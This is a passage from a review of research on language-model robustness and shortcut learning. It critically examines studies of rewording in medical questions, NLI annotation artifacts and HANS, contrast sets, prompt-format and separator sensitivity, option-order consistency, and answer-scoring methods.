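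Alkaeed concludes that even minor changes of wording can alter clinical advice and that such unpredictability is unacceptable. The numbers are weak evidence for this. The paper describes the valid-response rate as accuracy in one place but never defines a valid response exactly. It reports rates such as 99.23%, which 100 single answers can't produce. It gives no flip rates, so a reader can't tell how many answers changed in each direction. All five models are old by 2026 standards.

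Some of the changes also altered the meaning of the question. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The rephrasing method also swaps in "related" terms, which a program chooses by measuring how similar words are. Similar words can have different medical meanings, and when a swap changes the question, the model is not wrong to change its answer.

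Simple typing errors may matter less. Alkaeed cites a 2024 study, RAmBLA, in which GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed at 0.84 with three letters altered. In the same study, adding irrelevant sentences reduced two smaller models' performance by 20% and 38%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more stable.

### Names, credentials and framing

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces a broader test, ICE-Guard, which covers decisions in medicine and nine other fields, including hiring, lending, insurance and criminal justice. It consists of 3,000 short case descriptions, each in two versions. In a third of the cases, the versions differ in a demographic detail, such as the name James Smith or Jamal Washington. In another third, they differ in authority, such as whether a study came from Harvard or a community college. In the rest, they differ in framing, such as "95%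 of patients survived" or "5% of patients died". The researchers gave cases to 11 language models and counted how often the decision changed. The cases have no answer key, so the "flip rate" is what this report calls an output-change rate.

| Decisions that changed | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
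| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Average without finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing are bigger problems than demographics, which researchers have focused on most. They also measured a noise floor with 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and decisions changed in about 5% of them. The averages for authority and framing are barely above that floor, and they fall below it when finance is excluded. Authority has a clear effect in finance and hiring, and framing has one only in finance.

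The healthcare results show no sign of an effect larger than the noise floor, but the sample is too small to rule one out. Each model saw only ten of the 100 cases for each combination of field and type of change, so all the models together produced about 110 comparisons per combination. In healthcare, about four decisions changed for authority, four for framing and one for demographics. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of changed decisions for authority is 1.5% to 9.4%.

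The noise floor may not be pure noise, because changing punctuation or a synonym altered more decisions than changing a patient's name. One possible reason is that a synonym can slightly change the facts, whereas a new name leaves them as they were. In the paper's own example, "significant" and "substantial" do not mean quite the same thing in a medical report. The floor probably also differs between models. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.3% of its decisions over all three types of detail and Qwen3-32B changed 7.7%, so a single floor of 5% is too high for the first and may be too low for the second. Comparing each model with its own control pairs would be fairer.

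Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy in which the language model only extracts facts from the case, such as the severity of the condition, and an ordinary program with fixed rules makes the decision. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of changed decisions fell from 5.3% to 0.2%, and in healthcare it was below 1% across all the models. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. In medicine, an unusual patient may also not fit any of the fixed rules.

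### When a detail is clinically informative

The finance result shows why some people object to this kind of test. In one case, the model recommends buying a company's shares when a top-rated analyst at JP Morgan favours them, but not when the same praise comes from a private investor's blog. Basu and Chakraborty count the source as irrelevant because the company's figures are the same. But a good analyst may know something that isn't in the figures, and many careful people would give the analyst's opinion more weight.

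Medicine has many details like this. Doctors order portable X-rays for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a portable X-ray is some evidence of serious illness. A patient's sex changes how likely many diseases are. Even typing errors could matter if someone who normally writes clearly suddenly sends a garbled message, because confused language can be a sign of a stroke.

The objection can be put exactly. Let $y$ be the correct decision, $s$ the clinical facts in the case and $z$ the detail under test. The detail is uninformative if

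$$P(y\mid s,z)=P(y\mid s),$$

that is, if someone who knows the clinical facts learns nothing more about the correct decision from the detail. Whether this holds depends on how much $s$ contains. A patient's sex may help a doctor who knows only that the patient has chest pain, and add almost nothing once a scan has shown the cause. A study can therefore choose cases whose stated facts settle the decision, or details that cannot affect it, such as an extra space between two words.

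Researchers should have clinicians help decide whether a detail matters. Clinicians who don't know the purpose of the study can each read one version of each case and give their own decision. If their decisions differ no more between the two versions than between two doctors reading the same version, the detail probably doesn't matter. The doctors' disagreement also shows how many cases have no clear answer. This method takes many doctors and many cases, since a small study could easily miss a real difference. Doctors may also share a bias, which adding more doctors won't correct. If they all take women's pain less seriously, for example, their agreement would make that prejudice look like medical knowledge. Patients' later outcomes are a better standard when they are known.

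Comparisons between groups of real patients must also account for which diseases each group has. Suppose that a model detects 90% of cases of one disease and 60% of another, in men and women alike. If 80% of the men in the test have the first disease and 20% have the second, and the proportions are reversed for the women, the model will detect 84% of the men's cases and 66% of the women's. The gap comes entirely from the mix of diseases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by testing every demographic group on the same mix of diseases and of positive and negative images. The study also repeats its main result on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because the labels of the NIH collection come from written reports and some positive images show patients after treatment.

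Matching can account only for recorded differences. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks based on patient records miss failures caused by image properties that the records don't mention. Paired tests of text avoid this problem because only the edited detail changes. However, *Belief-Sim* (2026) cautions that a decision that changes with a demographic detail doesn't by itself prove that the model used a stereotype. An unchanged decision doesn't prove fairness either, because the model may infer the same information from something else in the text. For example, a message that never states the writer's sex may mention a husband.

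An informative detail can still be unsuitable for a program's task. A chest drain is excellent evidence that a patient has had a collapsed lung, so a program that searches old records for such patients could reasonably use it. But a program meant to find untreated patients in an emergency department couldn't reasonably rely on drains, because those patients don't have them yet.

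## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Suppose the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. This implies that at least three people are on the dock, contradicts the claim that the dock is empty, and leaves open whether she is supporting a family. Most fluent readers can work out the right answer, which makes shortcuts easier to identify than in medical tasks, where it can take a clinician to decide whether a detail in a patient's message matters.

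The two largest NLI datasets of the late 2010s were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how paid workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise, such as a photograph's caption, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. People who write many sentences at speed fall into habits. To contradict a caption, workers often added a word like "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a hypothesis the caption left open, they added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentence longer. For one it implied, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this substitution, because their example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors.

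### Answering from the second sentence alone

If these habits are strong enough, a model can predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. The partial-input test checks for this by training a model on the hypotheses and the correct answers, without the premises. Because this model gets only one sentence from each pair, it can't judge whether one follows from the other.

Gururangan and colleagues' model, a simple program that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, was right on 67.0% of SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, where the most common answer scores about 35%, the model scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3% on other kinds. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the most common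 answer on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published model that used both sentences (80.6%).

On the other four datasets, the network gave the most common answer every time. These are the four smallest datasets in the study, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so they may contain clues that the network had too little data to learn.

Poliak and colleagues point out that a model might judge a hypothesis from knowledge of the world, which is part of understanding language. A high score therefore isn't always a sign of careless writing. But hardly anyone would count a rule like "sentences about sleeping are contradictions" as knowledge of the world.

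A successful partial-input test shows that the data contain a clue, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it, since that model has more information available. To test whether full models use such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only model got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The difference in scores is suggestive, but items that one model gets wrong may also be ambiguous or mislabelled. And the hypothesis-only model scores 0% on the hard items by construction, so a model that scores 72.7% on them must have learned a good deal beyond those clues, most likely from the premise.

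*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from the MultiNLI test pairs. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, then scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, no better than always giving the most common answer. An older type of network still scored about 45%. The newer models' lower scores don't show that they ignore clues in the remaining sentence when the premise is present, because a pair with no premise is unlike anything in ordinary training data, and a model may react to the gap itself, as image models do to a grey square.

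Removing the easy items from the training data doesn't reliably fix the problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in the other two kinds of pair, so a model can learn to treat "no" as a sign that there is no contradiction.

### The word-overlap rule

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences, so a partial-input test can't find them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treat a premise as implying any hypothesis made entirely of its words. Under this rule, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", which is correct, but so does "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

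In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could get them right with a second shortcut based on negation. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show that a model is using the rule, because the 261 pairs are only about one in 1,500 of the training set. A model that got all such pairs wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point on test data with the same mix.

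Their challenge set, HANS, includes many of these rare pairs. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the rule gives the right answer for only half of them. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. One applies when the hypothesis copies an unbroken run of words from the premise, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other applies when the hypothesis copies a complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

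All four models in the study, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other types of pair, scoring 49% on those with clauses that follow words like "if".

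The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Workers recruited online scored 76%, and three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they weren't following the rule.

Low scores on HANS could come from the models' design or from their training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well and BERT's ordinary accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the data caused the low scores. The models may not have learned the general lesson, though. When the researchers left out the pairs in which a passive sentence does imply the hypothesis but kept those in which it doesn't, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means the answer is "no".

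### Changes that should alter the answer

A model that relies on word overlap would look very robust in many paired tests with irrelevant perturbations, often called invariance tests.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Model that always answers "implied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Implied | Implied |
| The judge was paid by the actor yesterday. | The actor paid the judge. | Implied | Implied |
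| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not implied | Implied |

The first two rows are an invariance test. The model passes it and would pass any other invariance test, because its answer never changes. Only the third row reveals the failure, because the correct answer changes there and the model's answer doesn't. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed testing for it systematically. Experts on a dataset take a test item and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set $C_k$. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item in it correctly, so over $K$ sets

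$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in C_k}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

The experts don't look at any model's answers while they edit, so the items aren't aimed at one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues edited ten datasets this way, and the strong models of the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items. Three of the ten datasets are shown here.

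| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency is low partly because the measure is strict, counting a set only if the model gets every item right. In the photograph task, a set has about three items. If the model's errors fell at random, it would get about 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611, or 29%, of the sets completely right, close to the 30.1% it got. The low consistency on this task therefore adds little information beyond the two accuracies.

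The third task uses pairs of sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks", where "with forks" belongs to "ate", and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". If the program's errors were random, it would get both sentences right in about 30% of the pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It tended to get one sentence right and its partner wrong, as it would if it were excessively invariant, deciding from the words before "with" and ignoring the ones after it.

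The edited items might also just be harder. On four datasets, team members scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on items their colleagues had edited than on the originals. The largest drop was on a reading task where the model lost 15.1 points, so added difficulty could explain nearly half of the model's loss there, but very little of its loss on film reviews. Like other perturbation tests, contrast sets can reveal failures but can't rule them out, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge.

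*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on both kinds of change. One of its tasks, deciding whether the last turn of a conversation contradicts what came before, is close to NLI. GPT-4o made the edits, and people checked them and relabeled the edited items where necessary. The figures below are changes in accuracy in percentage points, scaled down slightly for models that scored lower to begin with.

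| Edit | BERT | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | +3.9 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Different capitals | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Two people or things swapped | −8.5 | −7.2 | −11.5 | −1.5 |
| Negation added | −21.4 | −21.5 | −18.5 | −23.7 |

The two large language models from 2024 barely reacted to changes in spelling and capitalization, but they handled negation about as badly as the much smaller models. Testing only spelling would have made them look robust. Each type of edit had only about 100 items, so differences of a few points mean little. Some of the negations, such as "not unafraid" or "seldom", are hard to judge, so the new labels may be less certain than the old ones.

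To run either kind of test, researchers need to know whether an edit changed the meaning, and some use an NLI model to decide. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) counts an edit as harmless only if an NLI model classifies each version as implying the other. Human checks mostly agreed with the edits the program accepted. But in one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the NLI model assigned a 65% probability that the two were equivalent. A sentiment classifier should change its answer here. An NLI model that relies on word overlap would be especially likely to miss such a change, since nearly all the words are the same.

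### Finding shortcuts automatically

McCoy and colleagues had to guess which rule the models were using. *UNMASK* automates the guessing and then intervenes on each suspected shortcut. A language model first reads batches of training pairs, without their answers, and proposes surface patterns such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false of a pair. This produced 625 candidate patterns for MultiNLI.

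The program removes duplicates and tests whether each pattern goes with a particular answer, using the odds ratio

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(y\mid b)\,/\,(1-P(y\mid b))}{P(y\mid \text{no }b)\,/\,(1-P(y\mid \text{no }b))},$$

where $b$ means that the pattern is present and $y$ is the answer. When the hypothesis contains a negation word, for example, 53% of pairs are contradictions. The odds ratio is 2.86, which implies a rate of about 28% when there is no such word. A pattern has to pass this test on two separate parts of the data, and the program keeps the ten highest-ranked ones.

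After the screening step, GPT-4o edits sentence pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The program reruns the line of code to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the drop in the probability of the associated answer is large enough and statistically significant, the pattern counts as one the model uses. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

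| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Change in that answer's probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implied | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words in common | Implied | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Left open | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradicted | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
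| "Is" or "there" (or similar) in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicted | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" (or similar) in premise, "never" or "no" (or similar) in hypothesis | Contradicted | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both models therefore use the negation clue that the partial-input test found in the data, at least when they are also given the premise.

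The last row is weak evidence that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect a model, though *UNMASK* treats it as proof. The average change of 7.4 points is about as large as the one for negation words, so the pattern must have failed the test for statistical significance. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which would be about 17 pairs in the balanced sample of 5,000 used for the search. A larger sample might well have confirmed the effect. It is also a little odd that the pattern in the row above doesn't affect RoBERTa, because removing that pattern usually means removing a negation word, and negation words do affect RoBERTa.

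The edits seem sound, since 94 of 100 accepted edits checked kept the correct answer. But when a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. The patterns based on shared words also partly overlap, so adding up their effects would count part of them more than once.

A control experiment on film reviews makes the main results more convincing, because it shows that the method doesn't find an effect every time someone edits a text. Words like "superb" appear in positive reviews because they express the reviewer's verdict. The program tested 13 such patterns on BERT, and removing them while keeping the meaning changed the probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. However, this control used a single training run of one model.

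The researchers also used the verified patterns to train better models. In the method that worked best on HANS, a small model learns from the patterns alone, and the main model learns mostly what the small one can't predict. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Always answering "implied" would score 50%, so ordinary BERT did barely better than that. RoBERTa already avoided much of the problem without special training.

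### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

*UNMASK* can find only shortcuts that fit in a line of code. A model might instead associate a sentence's whole grammatical structure with a topic. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is located gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech.

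To study this in a controlled setting, they trained OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested each fact with its own pattern and with another subject's pattern. They also replaced words with synonyms, opposites or random words of the same part of speech, or rephrased the whole sentence. The results are for the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters.

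| Wording | Own pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Rephrased | 84% | 50% |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned to rely on sentence patterns, sometimes in place of meaning. The sharp drop in the second column supports the claim that the models rely on patterns. But the researchers deliberately used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words wouldn't reveal the subject. This left the pattern as one of the few clues to which fact they wanted. In one case, the model completed such a sentence about the United Kingdom with "England" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "London".

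The evidence that patterns override meaning is weaker. With random words, the model was right only 13% of the time, so the Paris example isn't typical of this experiment. The "opposites" also don't always reverse the meaning. One says a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" a country, which, if anything, means the place is connected to it.

The researchers then tested models as their developers had released them, using two tasks from a public training collection: judging the sentiment of tweets, and E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. They couldn't see which patterns each model had been trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. They then changed the wording and tested again. Each cell gives accuracy with familiar patterns first, then with unfamiliar ones.

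| | Tweets: synonyms | Tweets: opposites | E-SNLI: synonyms | E-SNLI: opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 46% → 33% | 61% → 46% | 35% → 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 67% → 22% | 84% → 81% | 53% → 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 50% → 44% | 53% → 22% | 58% → 41% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 50% → 14% | 44% → 21% | 89% → 72% |

Most of these drops would probably occur even if sentence patterns had no special effect. The "unfamiliar" prompts are ones the model has already failed, and it is likely to fail them again when a few words change to synonyms. Some of the samples also seem to be tiny. Llama's four scores for familiar patterns on the tweets are all multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six items. And the researchers' description of the problem requires high accuracy when the meaning stays the same, but on E-SNLI GPT-4o got 44% with synonyms and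 89% with opposites.

Some individual answers are more persuasive than the averages. When GPT-4o-mini was asked which attitude a cheerful tweet did *not* express, it replied that the tweet's attitude was positive. This is another example of excessive invariance, although the model may have treated the strange question as a mistake.

Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this collection. They didn't test models that reason step by step before answering, so the study doesn't show whether such models have the same problem.

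## Prompt format and the order of answer options

Rewriting a sentence can accidentally change its meaning, as some of the edits in the last section did. Researchers can avoid most of that risk by changing only the layout of a prompt, the text that a language model receives. For example, the correct answer to a question is the same whether the question begins with "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -". Yet Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that such choices could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

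One of their tasks gives the model a short passage and asks whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Here is an invented passage in two of the formats they compared.

```
passage:My neighbour is an engineer, so he must be shy.
 answer:
```

```
passage My neighbour is an engineer, so he must be shy.
 answer
```

The formats differ only in whether the separator is a colon or a space. Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four categories would score about 25%, so the colons must have led the model to particular wrong answers. This would happen if, for example, it nearly always chose a category that is rare in the data.

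### How FormatSpread works

Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread generates prompt formats from a small grammar. The grammar treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. FormatSpread can change the separators, the capitalisation of the descriptors and the characters between fields. In multiple-choice questions it can also relabel the options, for example from (A) and (B) to [I] and [II], and it changes the instructions to match. It keeps the same descriptor wording and the same worked examples. It excludes some combinations because nobody would write them, such as a line break after "Input" when the next field follows on the same line.

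A model's spread on a task is the gap between its best and worst format,

$$\text{spread}=\max_i m(p_i,D)-\min_i m(p_i,D),$$

where $m(p_i,D)$ is its accuracy with format $p_i$ on the test questions $D$. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread makes do with 40,000 by using Thompson sampling, which concentrates the testing on the most promising formats.

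Suppose the task's original format scores 50%. The program starts every format with a Beta(5, 5) distribution, a rough estimate centred on 50%. If one format then gets 16 of its first 20 questions right and another gets 6, their distributions become Beta(21, 9), centred on 70%, and Beta(11, 19), centred on 37%. In each round, the program draws a random value from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on 20 more questions. Formats with few results can still be chosen because their distributions are wide. Halfway through its budget, the program starts looking for the worst format instead. In a trial with 51,200 answers per task, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers evenly among the formats came within 4.

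Improving a prompt format by small steps probably wouldn't work. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily. It did in about a third of the chains, which is what a random order would give.

### Typical and extreme spreads

The 76-point figure is far from typical. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and with ten random formats per task the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The 87.6-point spread is the largest in the study, although the paper's abstract gives the 76-point figure, which is for LLaMA-2-13B.

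The medians for 10 and 320 formats are not comparable, because adding formats can only widen the gap between best and worst. Some gap would also appear by chance if all formats were equally good. Suppose any two formats differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10/1000}$, or 1 point. The gap between the best and worst of ten such formats would average about 2 points, and for 320 formats it would average about 4. The median of 7.5 points for ten formats is well above the 2 points expected by chance, but GPT-3.5's median of 6.4 for 320 formats is not far above the expected 4.

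Spread is also a worst-case measure, though an ordinary user might choose any of these formats. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy was about 4 points on the median task, so someone who picks a format at random would normally see differences of that size.

No format was best for every model. A format that beat another with LLaMA-2-7B also beat it with LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Comparing models on a single format is therefore unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of accuracies over several formats.

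### One character between worked examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested an even smaller change. Their prompts contained several worked examples before the question, and they varied only the character between the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The results below are for MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects.

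| | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

GPT-4o has the largest spread, but one separator, the question mark, causes most of it. The model averaged 69.3% over all 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but scored 33.0% with the question mark. Without that result, the standard deviation would be less than 6 points. The spread also depends on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was only 5.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.5 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

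Some of these separators make the prompt harder to read, because a question mark or a bracket already has a meaning in ordinary text. The models may have had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began. When Su and colleagues added a line stating which character separated the examples, average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, and from 52.2% to 77.8% for Llama-3.1-70B on a set of common-sense questions. Training a small model further on data with randomly varied separators did not help. The researchers suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with worked examples.

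### Reordering the options

A multiple-choice question has the same correct answer whichever option comes first. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, reversed, rotated and swapped the options in three sets of factual questions, including MMLU and ARC. They also tried other kinds of change, and gave the questions to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, their measure of consistency is the share of versions that received the most common answer:

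$$C_i=\frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},$$

where $n_i(y)$ is the number of times that answer $y$ appears and $N_i$ is the number of versions. If a model answers B, B, B and D to four versions of a question, its consistency is 0.75.

| Change to a factual question | Mean consistency |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 |
| Separators, spacing and capitals | 0.873 |
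| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that option order is the strongest source of instability. Consistency under reordering was even lower on questions about opinions and values, at 0.328.

The mean consistency of 0.485 for factual questions is low enough to need checking. If it is correct, the models got at most 48.5% of the reordered questions right, because a model's consistency on a question can't be lower than the share of versions it answers correctly. The correct answer is one of the answers being counted. Small or weak models could score that low, and the study names only the model families, but many models in these families can answer most ARC questions correctly.

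The inconsistency measured when answer options are shuffled could come from how the answers were counted. If an option moves from A to C and the model still chooses it, the model's letter changes but its answer doesn't. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels, such as numbers, back to the original letters. If they did not do the same for shuffled options, a model that always chose the correct option would look very inconsistent. This would affect the result for option order but not the ranking of the other changes.

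Position matters differently when a model grades other models' answers, because each option is a whole answer and possibly neither is objectively correct.

### The case that scoring causes the spread

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates for each. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, and the researchers did not select them for their effects. All the models had been trained to follow instructions, unlike most of those in Sclar and colleagues' study.

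A common method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text, instead of using its written reply. If a template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the model is likely to begin with "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that point may poorly predict which option it would choose. For open-ended questions, a program may search for particular words, and so penalise "fifty years" when the expected answer is "50 years".

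Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the two answers match. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The lowest score is what guessing would give. With a judge, its mean accuracy was 90.3% and the standard deviation was about 0.005, or half a percentage point. (The paper's text also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged answers, but 12 values with that standard deviation can't span more than about 0.023.)

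The judge also made the models' ranking more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the four open models, where 1 means all templates gave the same ranking and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| | Probability scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

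Two further results support their case. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings were about equally stable with the program and the judge (both 0.96). So the problem is programs that miss correct answers, not scoring by program in general. The researchers also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-trained relative of the models in the FormatSpread study. With a judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.141 to 0.018, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This suggests that newer models aren't the only reason for the steadier results.

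To check the judge's verdicts, three students marked 3,600 of the answers. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's on every set except NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories. Replacing the usual judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the ARC results for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

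The findings are also a reason to doubt some of the separator results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.6% on ARC-Challenge with Hua and colleagues' judge, but scored at most 47.7% with any of Su and colleagues' separators. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 90.3% and 69.7%. The prompts differed, but worked examples shouldn't lower a model's accuracy this much. Su and colleagues' procedure probably missed many correct answers, and some separators may have lowered scores by changing how the models phrased their replies.

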